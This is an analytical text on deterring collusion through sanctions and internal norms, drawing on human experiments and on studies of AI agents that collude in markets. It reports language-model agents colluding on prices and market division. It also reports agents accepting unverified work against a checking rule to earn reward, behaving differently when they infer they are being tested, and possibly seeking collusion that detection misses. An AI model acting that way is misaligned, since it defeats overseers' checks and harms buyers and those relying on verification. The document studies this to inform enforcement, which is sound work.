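If the expected sanction, pS, is above the gain from collusion, Δπ, and the rule is well drafted, a self-interested firm and a firm with an internal norm both compete, and an observer can't tell them apart. They may behave differently if enforcement stops, a breach is undetectable or the rule is badly drafted.

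Suppose the authority closes, so that p falls to zero for every kind of collusion. In the Cournot example, two self-interested firms that are patient enough can divide the market as soon as they know this. A firm with an n of 400 still refuses, because 400 is more than the rent of 356. A firm with an n of only 200 divides the market too, so having a norm does not guarantee compliance.

Suppose that the authority is still working but cannot detect the output cut described earlier, which leaves market shares unchanged and earns each firm a rent of 144. No fine deters a self-interested firm from making this cut, because the firm would never have to pay the fine. A firm with an n of 200 does not cut output if it regards the cut as a breach. The norm and an expected sanction of 156 are together enough to keep the same firm from dividing the market, which is more profitable than the output cut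 but visible to the authority.

Bowles argues that norms matter most when nobody can write or enforce a complete contract. An employer, for instance, cannot list everything that counts as working well, and a court could not check whether an employee had done it. An authority has the same difficulty with collusion, since it can penalise only conduct it can describe and prove.

A badly drafted rule may permit conduct it should forbid. For example, if low market concentration were the only requirement for recovering from a sanction, two firms could meet it and still keep a collusive rent of about 222 a round. Self-interested firms would do so. A firm with an internal norm would too if its norm was to obey the written limit, but might not if its norm was to compete.

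A rule may also forbid things it should permit. Suppose that, to prevent market division, an authority orders each firm to make equal amounts of both products. The Cournot firms could obey by each making 36.7 units of A and 36.7 of B. Buyers would pay the same price as under ordinary competition, but each firm would make more of the product that is more expensive for it to make, and together they would waste 200 a round. A self-interested firm would ignore the order unless the expected sanction was at least 100, its own share of the waste. A firm with an internal norm of obeying the authority and an n above 100 would comply even if nobody checked.

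| Situation | Self-interested firm | Firm with an internal norm |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement stops | Colludes if it pays | Competes if n is at least the rent |
| The breach is undetectable | Colludes if it pays | Competes if n is at least the rent and it regards the conduct as a breach |
| The rule has a loophole | Uses it | Depends on whether it follows the wording or the purpose |
| The rule forbids harmless conduct | Disobeys if the expected sanction is small | May obey at a cost to itself and others |

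Measuring n requires observing an agent that believes it can break the rule unnoticed, which is difficult to arrange with AI agents. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research in which language models behaved differently when they inferred someone was testing them. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weak evidence of an internal norm.

### Can a fine weaken the norm?

If n does not depend on S, even a small fine helps, because it raises the left-hand side of the inequality pS + n ≥ Δπ. Bowles calls the general form of this assumption separability, which means that incentives and moral motives each affect behaviour without changing the effect of the other. If a fine makes people care less about the rule itself, separability fails. The fine then "crowds out" the norm, and a small fine may not help.

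Suppose that Δπ is 150 and a firm's n is 200. The firm complies without any sanction. The authority then introduces a fine with an expected value of 80, which lowers n to 40. The expected fine and n now total 120, less than 150, so the fine causes the firm to start colluding.

The effect of changing the size of a fine depends on how crowding out works. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, distinguish categorical effects, which come from the mere presence of an incentive, from marginal effects, which depend on its size. In the table, the categorical effect lowers n to 40 whenever there is a fine, while the marginal effect lowers n by twice the expected fine until n reaches zero. Both give the same result at 80.

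| Expected fine | n with a categorical effect | Firm complies? | n with a marginal effect | Firm complies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | Yes | 200 | Yes |
| 40 | 40 | No | 120 | Yes |
| 80 | 40 | No | 40 | No |
| 120 | 40 | Yes | 0 | No |
| 160 | 40 | Yes | 0 | Yes |

The firm colludes at every expected fine below 110 with the categorical effect, and at expected fines between 50 and 150 with the marginal effect. An expected fine of 150 or more secures compliance in both cases because it deters the firm even without the norm. Crowding out therefore does not contradict the claim that pS ≥ Δπ is sufficient. It matters when an authority cannot make the expected fine that high, perhaps because detection is rare or the law caps fines, and assumes that a weaker sanction is better than none.

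If a sanction makes people angry, n could become negative. With an n of −50, deterring the firm in the example would take an expected fine of 200 instead of 150. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe how the Boston Fire Department ended unlimited paid sick leave in December 2001 and began to dock the pay of firefighters who took more than 15 days. The number of sick days rose from 6,432 to 13,431 the next year. But this is an anecdote, and the department had also cancelled the firefighters' holiday bonuses in the meantime.

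### The day-care fines

The best-known evidence of a fine that backfired comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000). The researchers studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children. For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then, at six randomly chosen centres, they introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. This was about $2.70 at the time, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. They removed the fine after 12 weeks.

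| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled at the centres that fined parents and stayed high after the fine ended. The parents knew the staff would notice if they were late, so low detection cannot explain the result.

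In one of Gneezy and Rustichini's two main explanations, the parents are entirely selfish. Their contract did not mention a penalty for lateness, so they had to guess what might happen if they were late too often. A parent might have feared, for example, a 5 per cent chance of losing a place worth 1,000 shekels, an expected cost of 50 shekels. Parents then inferred from the fine that the worst consequence was a payment of 10 shekels. In this explanation, the fine lowered the sanction that parents expected rather than weakening a norm, and they continued to expect the lower sanction after the fine ended.

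The other explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness that they should not abuse. Once that time had a price, they felt free to buy as much as they liked. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019) call this explanation intuitively powerful, and Bowles also favours it, though he notes that others are possible.

Gneezy and Rustichini concluded that their data could not rule out either account. Parents' behaviour after the fine ended seems easier to explain by what they had learned. If parents were late because they were paying for the service, one would expect them to stop being late when they no longer paid. To explain why they didn't, the researchers had to add another norm, "Once a commodity, always a commodity."

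The two explanations have different implications for an authority that publishes its penalties. If parents came late because they learned that the penalty was mild, the authority can avoid the problem by including a severe penalty in the published list. The sanction ladder of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues does this by ending in suspension. If the fine turned an obligation into a purchase, even a complete list might weaken the norm.

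A French city that later fined late parents at its day-care centres did not get the Haifa result. The city had involved parents in the planning and justified the fine by the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort. Parents therefore had no reason to think that a fine was the worst that could happen, and the city's justification reminded them of the moral reason to be on time. The outcome is consistent with both explanations of what went wrong in Haifa.

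### Evidence from experiments

Bowles reviewed 41 experiments and found that separability commonly fails, usually because incentives weaken ethical motives. In one experiment, Cardenas and colleagues asked people in rural Colombia who depended on forests for their living to choose how much to take from a shared resource that represented a forest. Taking more benefited the individual but left the group worse off. For eight rounds, without any rules or discussion, participants took an amount about midway between what was best for the group and what was best for themselves.

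The researchers then let some groups talk to each other and imposed a limit on others, enforced by inspections and fines. The expected fine was too small to make obeying the limit the most profitable choice. Groups that could talk took less from the forest than before. Groups that faced fines kept close to the limit at first, but after two rounds they took more and more. In the last three rounds they behaved almost as if they cared only about their own earnings, and gave up only a fifth as much income to protect the forest as the groups that talked.

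This resembles the middle rows of the table above, where the fine is large enough to weaken the norm but too small to replace it. Participants may also have overestimated the risk of a fine at first and then learned from experience how low it was. This would explain why compliance fell over time, but not why people ended up less restrained than they had been with no fine.

An experiment by Falkinger and colleagues suggests that an incentive can reduce cooperation after it is removed. Some participants played a game with an effective incentive to contribute to a common fund. When they later played without the incentive, they contributed 26 per cent less than people who had never had it. An authority that withdraws a failed sanction may therefore not regain the original level of compliance.

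The later survey by Bowles and Polanía-Reyes covers 50 experiments and proposes four ways in which incentives can change motives:

- They reveal something about the person who imposes them, such as distrust.
- They suggest which kind of behaviour is appropriate.
- They make people feel controlled.
- They affect the motives that people learn over time.

Incentives can also strengthen moral motives, though Bowles and Polanía-Reyes find this less common in their survey. It happens in some experiments where group members pay to fine those who do not contribute. People may see a fine from their peers as a sign of disapproval, but one from an outsider as only the price of their conduct. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes conclude that well-designed fines can minimize crowding out or even reverse it.

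They also point out that many incentives work almost exactly as ordinary economics predicts. In Italy, former convicts committed fewer crimes if they could expect a longer sentence for a new conviction. In *The Devil is in the Details*, an essay on a later book by Bowles, Kranton (2017) accepts that incentives have led to worse outcomes in many studies but writes that the mechanism "remains largely hidden". She argues that economists need to study the institutions and social norms of each setting. Until they do, it is hard to use a result from one place to predict whether a fine will backfire in another.

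Most of this evidence comes from individuals, many of them in anonymous games, and firms may behave differently. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes do mention a case involving organisations, in which Norway introduced fines to shorten hospital stays and the stays became longer. But hospitals probably have stronger professional norms than sellers of a bulk commodity. A fine cannot crowd out an internal norm in an agent that has none, though it can still change the agent's beliefs about likely penalties.

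### Firms that comply when fines look too small

Some firms appear to obey rules even when the expected fine is too small to make them, unlike the day-care parents, who disobeyed despite a fine. The economist Winston Harrington (not the Harrington who studies cartel penalties) described this pattern in 1988, and economists call it the Harrington paradox. American firms in the late 1970s and early 1980s mostly complied with environmental rules, even though inspections were rare, regulators seldom punished violators, and the expected fine was low compared with the cost of compliance.

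Internal norms would explain why a firm complies even when breaking a rule would gain it more than the expected sanction. If breaking the rule saves the firm 150 and the expected fine is 80, a firm that complies must give the norm a weight, n, of at least 70. This inference holds only if the observer has measured both the gain and the expected sanction correctly, and most of the other explanations give reasons to doubt the measure of the sanction.

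Harrington's own explanation was that regulators watch firms with a bad record more closely, so a firm complies partly to get off the watch list. The Cournot example shows how this can make a small fine effective. Suppose the authority keeps the two firms together on one of two lists. On the ordinary list, it detects collusion in one round out of ten, and when it does, it moves the firms to the watch list without fining them. On the watch list, it fines the firms if it catches them colluding, and each round in which they compete gives them a one-in-ten chance of returning to the ordinary list.

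With a discount factor of 0.9, the chance of returning to the ordinary list is worth about 114 to each firm, because it can collude again there. An expected fine of about 241 is therefore enough to make the firms compete while they are on the watch list, although the rent is 356. They spend half of all rounds on the watch list and never pay a fine. An observer who compared the expected fine with the rent would conclude that each firm had an n of at least 114, but in this example n is zero. The scheme secures compliance only part of the time, because the firms collude whenever they are on the ordinary list.

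Firms may also report their own violations. If regulators are lenient with firms that do, many violations will come to light without an inspection, so the inspection rate will understate the chance that the regulator finds out.

Compliance may also be less complete than it looks. In 2001, Norway's pollution authority found no serious violations, but 80 per cent of firms had committed minor ones. Inspections were infrequent and penalties for minor violations were light, while serious violations could bring very strict punishment. Firms that respond only to sanctions would behave in roughly this way, so the pattern is no evidence of an internal norm.

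A regulator could test these explanations by permanently ending inspections for some firms and telling them so. Firms that had complied only to stay off a watch list would start breaking the rules, while firms with a large enough n would not. A firm might still comply because it feared lawsuits or losing customers, so the regulator would have to look at violations that outsiders could not discover.

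## What AI agents do when collusion is penalised

Deterrence is easier to test on AI agents than on real firms, because researchers can replay the same market with and without a sanction. In a direct test of the deterrence inequality, researchers would tell the agents the sanction's probability p and size S, set the expected sanction first below and then above the collusive rent, and change nothing else. None of the collusion experiments below does all of this. Each changes the payoff from collusion or what the agents read about it, and some change both.

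### Enforcement against a written ban

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran their Cournot market under three conditions. In the ungoverned condition, firms were told only to maximise long-run profit. In the written-ban condition, firms also read a notice that prohibited collusion, market division and output restriction and warned that someone might be monitoring them. In the enforcement condition, firms faced the detection program and the sanction ladder, and before each decision they read a notice about their own status and their rival's.

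Three language models ran the firms: OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, xAI's Grok-4 Fast and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played against a copy of itself and against the other two, which makes six pairings. Each pairing played 15 runs per condition, making 90 per condition across all six.

The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) by how specialised the firms were and how concentrated each product's market was. A competing firm in this market puts 64 per cent of its output into the product it makes cheaply. A run counts as severe if, for instance, a firm puts more than about 84 per cent into one product. The output shares in the table are calculated from the average specialisation the researchers report.

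| | No governance | Written ban | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Severe collusion (grade 4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Strong or severe collusion (grade 3 or 4) | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average share of a firm's output in its main product | 78% | 78% | 65% |
| Both firms' profit per run | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

Enforcement lowered the average grade in all six pairings, by 0.9 to 1.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The written ban made almost no difference on average. With the ban, the grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini.

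### What the governed firms responded to

The software acted in 81 of the 90 governed runs, so the threat of sanctions did not usually deter the firms from the start. Early violations fit the theory, because a self-interested firm would collude until it received its free warning. But fines outnumbered warnings, so firms often kept colluding after a warning and paid fines. The agents seem to have learned from receiving sanctions more than they were deterred by the prospect of them.

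Whether the expected sanction exceeded the rent is unknown, because the researchers define p, S and Δπ but report no values for them. A firm paid a fine in about 5 per cent of all rounds if each run lasted 50 rounds, as in the original market of Lin and colleagues, or about 10 per cent if it lasted 25. The heaviest fine, a whole round's profit, deters market division only if p is at least 0.20 in rounds of collusion. Because the firms did not collude in every round, p in those rounds was probably higher than 5 to 10 per cent, but it may not have reached 0.20. The researchers could calculate it from the enforcement log, which records every case and fine.

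Besides mentioning penalties, the notices included advice to "diversify across commodities" and to avoid lasting specialisation. A firm that simply followed this advice would get a lower grade, because the grade measures specialisation and concentration. The written ban also prohibited specialisation, but it never changed, whereas each firm learned from the notices every round whether it was under review and what would restore its standing. Separating the effect of the advice from that of the fines would require a group of firms that received the same notices but never paid a fine, and the three conditions include no such group.

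The profit figures raise a more basic doubt about whether the ungoverned firms gained anything by dividing the market. Together they earned 79,829 in an average run, while two competing firms would together earn 2,889 a round, or about 144,000 over 50 rounds. The ungoverned firms therefore beat competition only if an average run lasted no more than 27 rounds. At least some runs lasted 25 rounds, because one of the published notices comes from round 25. The paper's comparison with competition does not resolve the doubt, because it seems to compare a whole run's profit with the benchmark for a single round.

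If the runs lasted more than 27 rounds, the firms on average divided the market but earned less than they would have by competing, as in the older runs, where each firm made 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The rent from collusion was then negative, so competing was more profitable even without a sanction. Enforcement still changed what the agents did, but the experiment would show that they followed notices and avoided fines, not that they gave up a profitable arrangement because the expected sanction was larger than the rent.

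The governed firms earned 13,014 less per run than the ungoverned ones. Even if each of the 427 fines had taken 1,800, a full round's profit under market division, fines would account for only about 8,500 of this difference, and the few suspensions for about 1,000 more. The firms must therefore also have earned less from their sales. Buyers benefit if this happened because prices fell, but not if it happened because firms made more of the product that costs them more to make, which is one way to follow the advice to diversify.

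### A penalty the agents did not know about

Garra tested the effect of financial incentives separately from the effect of prompt wording. In his market, two agents running on the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 sell competing versions of a product and set prices for 300 periods. He used two prompts, both with the goal of earning the highest long-run profit. The cautious prompt also includes an instruction to do nothing that undermines profitability, while the bold prompt includes a statement that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales.

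His collusion index is 0 at the competitive price of 1.47 and 1 at the monopoly price of 1.93. The table gives its average over the last 50 periods, with seven runs for each combination.

| | Index, cautious prompt | Runs above the competitive price, cautious prompt | Index, bold prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 0.569 | 7 of 7 | −0.166 |
| Warning in the prompt, no penalty | 0.242 | 6 of 7 | −0.044 |
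| Penalty, no warning | 0.080 | 3 of 7 | −0.091 |

With the bold prompt, prices averaged slightly below the competitive level even without a regulator, so there was little collusion to deter. The results from the cautious prompt are more informative about deterrence.

The penalty follows Harrington's idea of damages based on the overcharge. Each period, the regulator multiplies the difference between a firm's price and the competitive price by the units the firm sold, and adds 15 per cent of the result to a running total that otherwise shrinks by a tenth per period. It multiplies this total by a detection probability and subtracts the product from the firm's profit. The probability is 2 per cent at low prices and rises once the average price has stayed more than a fifth of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. The regulator subtracts the expected penalty every period instead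 of drawing a fine at random, so the agents' attitude to risk does not matter.

Garra's published parameters are enough to check the deterrence inequality, although he did not choose the constants to satisfy it. The next table gives the amounts per firm per period when both firms hold the same price for a long time. For comparison, a firm earns about 22.3 under competition.

| Collusion index | Extra profit from colluding | Penalty | Extra profit after the penalty |
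|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 0.4 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 4.6 |
| 0.57 | 8.9 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| 0.8 | 10.9 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 16.3 | −4.9 |

The penalty exceeds the rent only when the index is above about 0.8. At 0.57, where the unregulated firms were, the penalty would take away less than 60 per cent of the rent. Two firms maximising their joint profit after the penalty would have settled at about 0.4. The agents' prices fell further than the inequality requires, to an index of 0.08, where the extra profit is only about 1.4.

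One possible reason is that the penalty makes collusion less stable. A firm that undercuts its rival also reduces its own overcharge, so the penalty makes undercutting more attractive, and collusion can break down while it is still profitable. Another possible reason is that the agents couldn't work out what the penalty was for. The running total takes more than six periods to halve, so a firm that lowers its price is still penalised for its earlier prices. Chance may also have contributed. Garra tests whether the two prompts differ but not whether the penalty changed prices, and he calls the estimates exploratory.

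The agents were not told the formula or that a regulator existed, and a search of their plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" found no clear sign that they had noticed one. To them, the penalty must have looked like weak demand at high prices. The result is therefore evidence that language models adapt to payoffs, which the deterrence inequality requires, but not that they weigh a threat before acting.

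The warning told agents that a regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices might trigger penalties, but no penalty ever came. An agent that learned from experience should have stopped expecting one well before period 250. The index was nevertheless less than half its unregulated level in the last 50 periods. The agents may never have revised their belief, or they may have read the warning as a hint about how to behave.

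Garra also added a third seller that set random prices close to the competitive level. This pushed prices below the competitive benchmark with both prompts, but it works by giving buyers an alternative, so the result provides little evidence about sanctions.

### Why words work in one market and not in another

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that words had a much stronger effect than Garra had found. Pairs of GPT-5-mini agents told to maximise profit over a long horizon set prices 57 per cent above the competitive level. When they were also told to avoid collusion, without being told how, they set prices 29 per cent below it. Each condition had five runs.

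An agent that obeyed only out of self-interest would have stopped at the competitive price, because going lower alone would reduce its profit. These agents gave up profit to follow an instruction that nobody enforced. In this respect they behaved like agents with a strong internal norm, although the norm came from the prompt.

GPT-5 Mini is also the model whose collusion got worse under the written ban in the Cournot market, so the difference must come from the instructions, the market or the way the researchers measured collusion. In a pricing market, "do not collude" obviously means charging less. In the Cournot market, competing firms specialise too, and the ban told agents both to avoid specialising and to maximise their own profit. An agent could easily conclude that making mostly the cheaper product was fair competition. The grade also ignores prices, so an agent that responded to the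 ban by selling more of its main product would help buyers but still look collusive. Because the two experiments differ in all three respects, they can't show which one matters.

Written prohibitions sometimes constrain AI agents very tightly, although the Cournot experiment alone might suggest otherwise. An authority still can't rely on them, because it can't predict when they will work and because the firm writes the prompt. Keppo and colleagues point out that a firm may have no incentive to include such an instruction and that an authority may be unable to check that it did.

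### Collusion that outlasts its reward

The experiments so far penalise collusion, or warn against it, from the beginning or soon after. Authorities usually intervene later, once collusion is established. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studies this case, though not in a market.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each test a piece of code and then judge whether the other's work is correct. A rule allows them to accept the other's work only after reading the complete record of how it was done. They can exchange only two rounds of messages of 200 characters each, and the complete record is always too long to send, so they must reject to obey the rule. But the agents earn points for judging correctly, and since most of the work is good, accepting earns more points. Cahyono counts an episode as collusive if both accept anyway, which puts whoever relies on the checks at risk.

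Fifteen pairs of agents from each of three models played until they had colluded twice. Each pair's saved history was then replayed under different changes. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
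| Penalty of 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Reward stops, and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No reward at any time | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The penalty applied to every acceptance that broke the rule, so p was 1, yet the agents did not stop. Whether they should have depends on the payoffs. Each agent gets 10 points if its own verdict is right and another 10 if its partner's verdict on its work is right. The next table shows Alice's points when both have done their work correctly, with her points after the penalty in brackets.

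| | Bob accepts | Bob rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice accepts** | 20 (10) | 10 (0) |
| **Alice rejects** | 10 (10) | 0 (0) |

Without the penalty, Alice gains 10 points by accepting, whatever Bob does. The penalty cancels this gain, so her points depend only on Bob's verdict. The two agents together still do better by colluding, because each gets 10 points if both accept and none if both reject. In the deterrence inequality, the rent is 20 and the expected sanction is 10, so deterrence would have required a penalty of more than 20.

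If each agent's answer is right only 90 per cent of the time, Alice loses 2 points on average by accepting, after the penalty, but both agents are still 6 points better off if both accept than if both reject. They are then in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where patient agents can keep colluding, so collusion that survives this penalty is not evidence against the inequality.

The audit message came with the same 10-point loss, but it told the agent that it had lost the points because its acceptance broke the rule. With the message, collusion between GPT-6-Luna agents fell in all 15 histories. The fall was much smaller for the other two models, and for Gemini it could be due to chance. For GPT-6-Luna, knowing the reason for a fine had more effect than the fine itself. The message may have corrected the agent's beliefs, since an agent can't tell from an unexplained loss which action caused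 it. It may also have reminded the agent of the rule, which could be enough to change the decision of an agent whose own points no longer depended on it.

When the reward stops, the rent is zero. An agent that cares only about points then has no reason to accept or reject, so it should follow the rule. Pairs that had never received a reward did so in every episode. But most pairs that had earned points by breaking the rule kept breaking it, even after Cahyono told them that the points had ended. When he also deleted the instruction to maximise reward for GPT-6-Luna, its pairs still colluded in 59 per cent of episodes. The parents in Haifa likewise kept arriving late after their fine ended.

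The agents' habit of colluding depended on their memory. Erasing all of it ended collusion in every history, but erasing part of it often did not. In a small pilot, GPT-6-Luna agents that could remember only their last five episodes stopped colluding as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. In the Cournot market of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, agents carry written plans and insights from round to round, so a firm could return from a suspension with its notes on market division intact.

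Replacing one of the colluders did not solve the problem either. When the reward was stopped, the newcomer always followed the rule, but the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56 to 99 per cent of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward stayed in place, collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, they colluded in 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. DeepSeek agents colluded every time, whether one or both were new.

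Removing the cause worked better. When Cahyono lifted the limit on messages so that agents could obey the rule and still judge correctly, former colluders read the full records. They accepted faulty work in only 2 of the 135 cases where he had planted it.

In another pilot, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete record, and warned that a "no" would lose the partner 10 points. Colluding agents had just accepted their partner's work in 50 of 60 verdicts, but they answered the auditor truthfully all 60 times. An authority may therefore be able to learn a lot about collusion by asking such agents, at least until someone trains or instructs them to lie.

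It is unclear how far these findings apply to markets. Cahyono tried a pricing game with GPT-6-Luna, but new agents started above the monopoly price, near the highest price they were shown. Because the agents had no competitive behaviour to return to, he could not tell persistent collusion from a habit of pricing high.

### Do the agents punish each other?

Making it more attractive to breach a collusive agreement can break collusion that depends on the fear of retaliation. This approach will not work if AI agents charge high prices without that fear.

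The price patterns in experiments are ambiguous. In Garra's unregulated market, agents tended to lower their price after the rival lowered its own, which looks like retaliation. But this response was stronger with the bold prompt, where prices were low, than with the cautious one, where they were high. If retaliation had been keeping prices high, one would expect the response to be stronger with the cautious prompt.

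Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, test directly for retaliation. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price for a single period, and compare what its rival does next in the two markets. Both markets use the same random numbers, so nearly all of the difference comes from the forced cut. A rival that fully matches the cut scores 1. A rival that only maximises its current profit also partly follows the cut, scoring between 0.29 and 0.44, so only higher scores count as punishment.

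| Agent in the pricing market | Response to a price cut |
|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 1.30 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 1.01 |
| gpt-oss-20b, prompted | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against copies of itself | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that copies its last price | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, trained against a rival that undercuts | 1.00 |

Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error what each action is worth in each situation, retaliate much as the theory predicts. GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine prompted language models that did, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. Most agents that wrote about price wars never started one. Some agents seemed to follow a fixed rule about numbers. When Tran and Yu multiplied all amounts of money by ten, which should make no difference, Qwen3-8B's prices went from far above the monopoly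 price to almost exactly that price.

Keppo and colleagues report contrary evidence. Using a model derived from DeepSeek-R1, they found that two patient agents priced 22 per cent above the competitive level, a patient and an impatient agent 10 per cent above it, and two impatient agents barely above it. The increase fell to 7 per cent when one of two patient agents could not see its rival's past prices. With five sellers, it was 3 per cent. Retaliation would produce this pattern, because it works only if agents care about the future and can see when a rival cuts its price. But telling an agent to consider only current profit changes how it prices even if nobody retaliates, and an agent that can't see its rival's prices can't follow them upwards. Keppo and colleagues do not claim to have identified the mechanism.

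The limits calculated from the stability condition do not apply to an agent that charges a high price out of habit. Undercutting might already be profitable, but the agent does not try it. Leniency would be unlikely to tempt such an agent, because it works by making a breach more profitable, and the agent never considers one. A sanction that satisfies pS ≥ Δπ could also fail, because the agent has to try a lower price before it can discover that competing is more profitable. Tran and Yu found the same obstacle in training. A price war would have been profitable against a rival that undercut, but no language model learned to wage one unless the researchers forced price wars into its training, because it rarely tried one.

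Training can nevertheless teach a language model to respond to punishment. Against a rival that copied its last price, the small model Qwen3-0.6B learned that the rival would match its price cuts, and it stopped undercutting. It kept its prices high even when paired with a copy of itself that would not have retaliated. In this case the threat of punishment deterred price cuts, but an authority could try to use the same process to deter collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, whose software issues sanctions, suggest training agents on those sanctions but have not tested this.

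### How current the tested models are

None of these experiments on penalties used the strongest models available in October 2026. Garra chose DeepSeek-V3.1 because GPT-4, the model used in the study he was reproducing, was too expensive. His whole experiment cost about $100. The Cournot experiment used small, fast models from 2025. Cahyono's three models are newer, but two are light versions of larger models.

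Stronger models may behave more like the agents in the theory. GPT-5.2 was the only prompted model that retaliated in the pricing market. In a separate trading market, GPT-5.5 came very close to the competitive equilibrium, while weaker models followed rules that ignored market conditions. GPT-5-mini raised prices by 57 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for the smaller DeepSeek model. These results cover only a few models in different settings, so the pattern may not hold. If it does, expected sanctions should become a better guide to what stronger agents do. Loopholes should too, because an agent that can calculate pS can also look for forms of collusion where p is close to zero.
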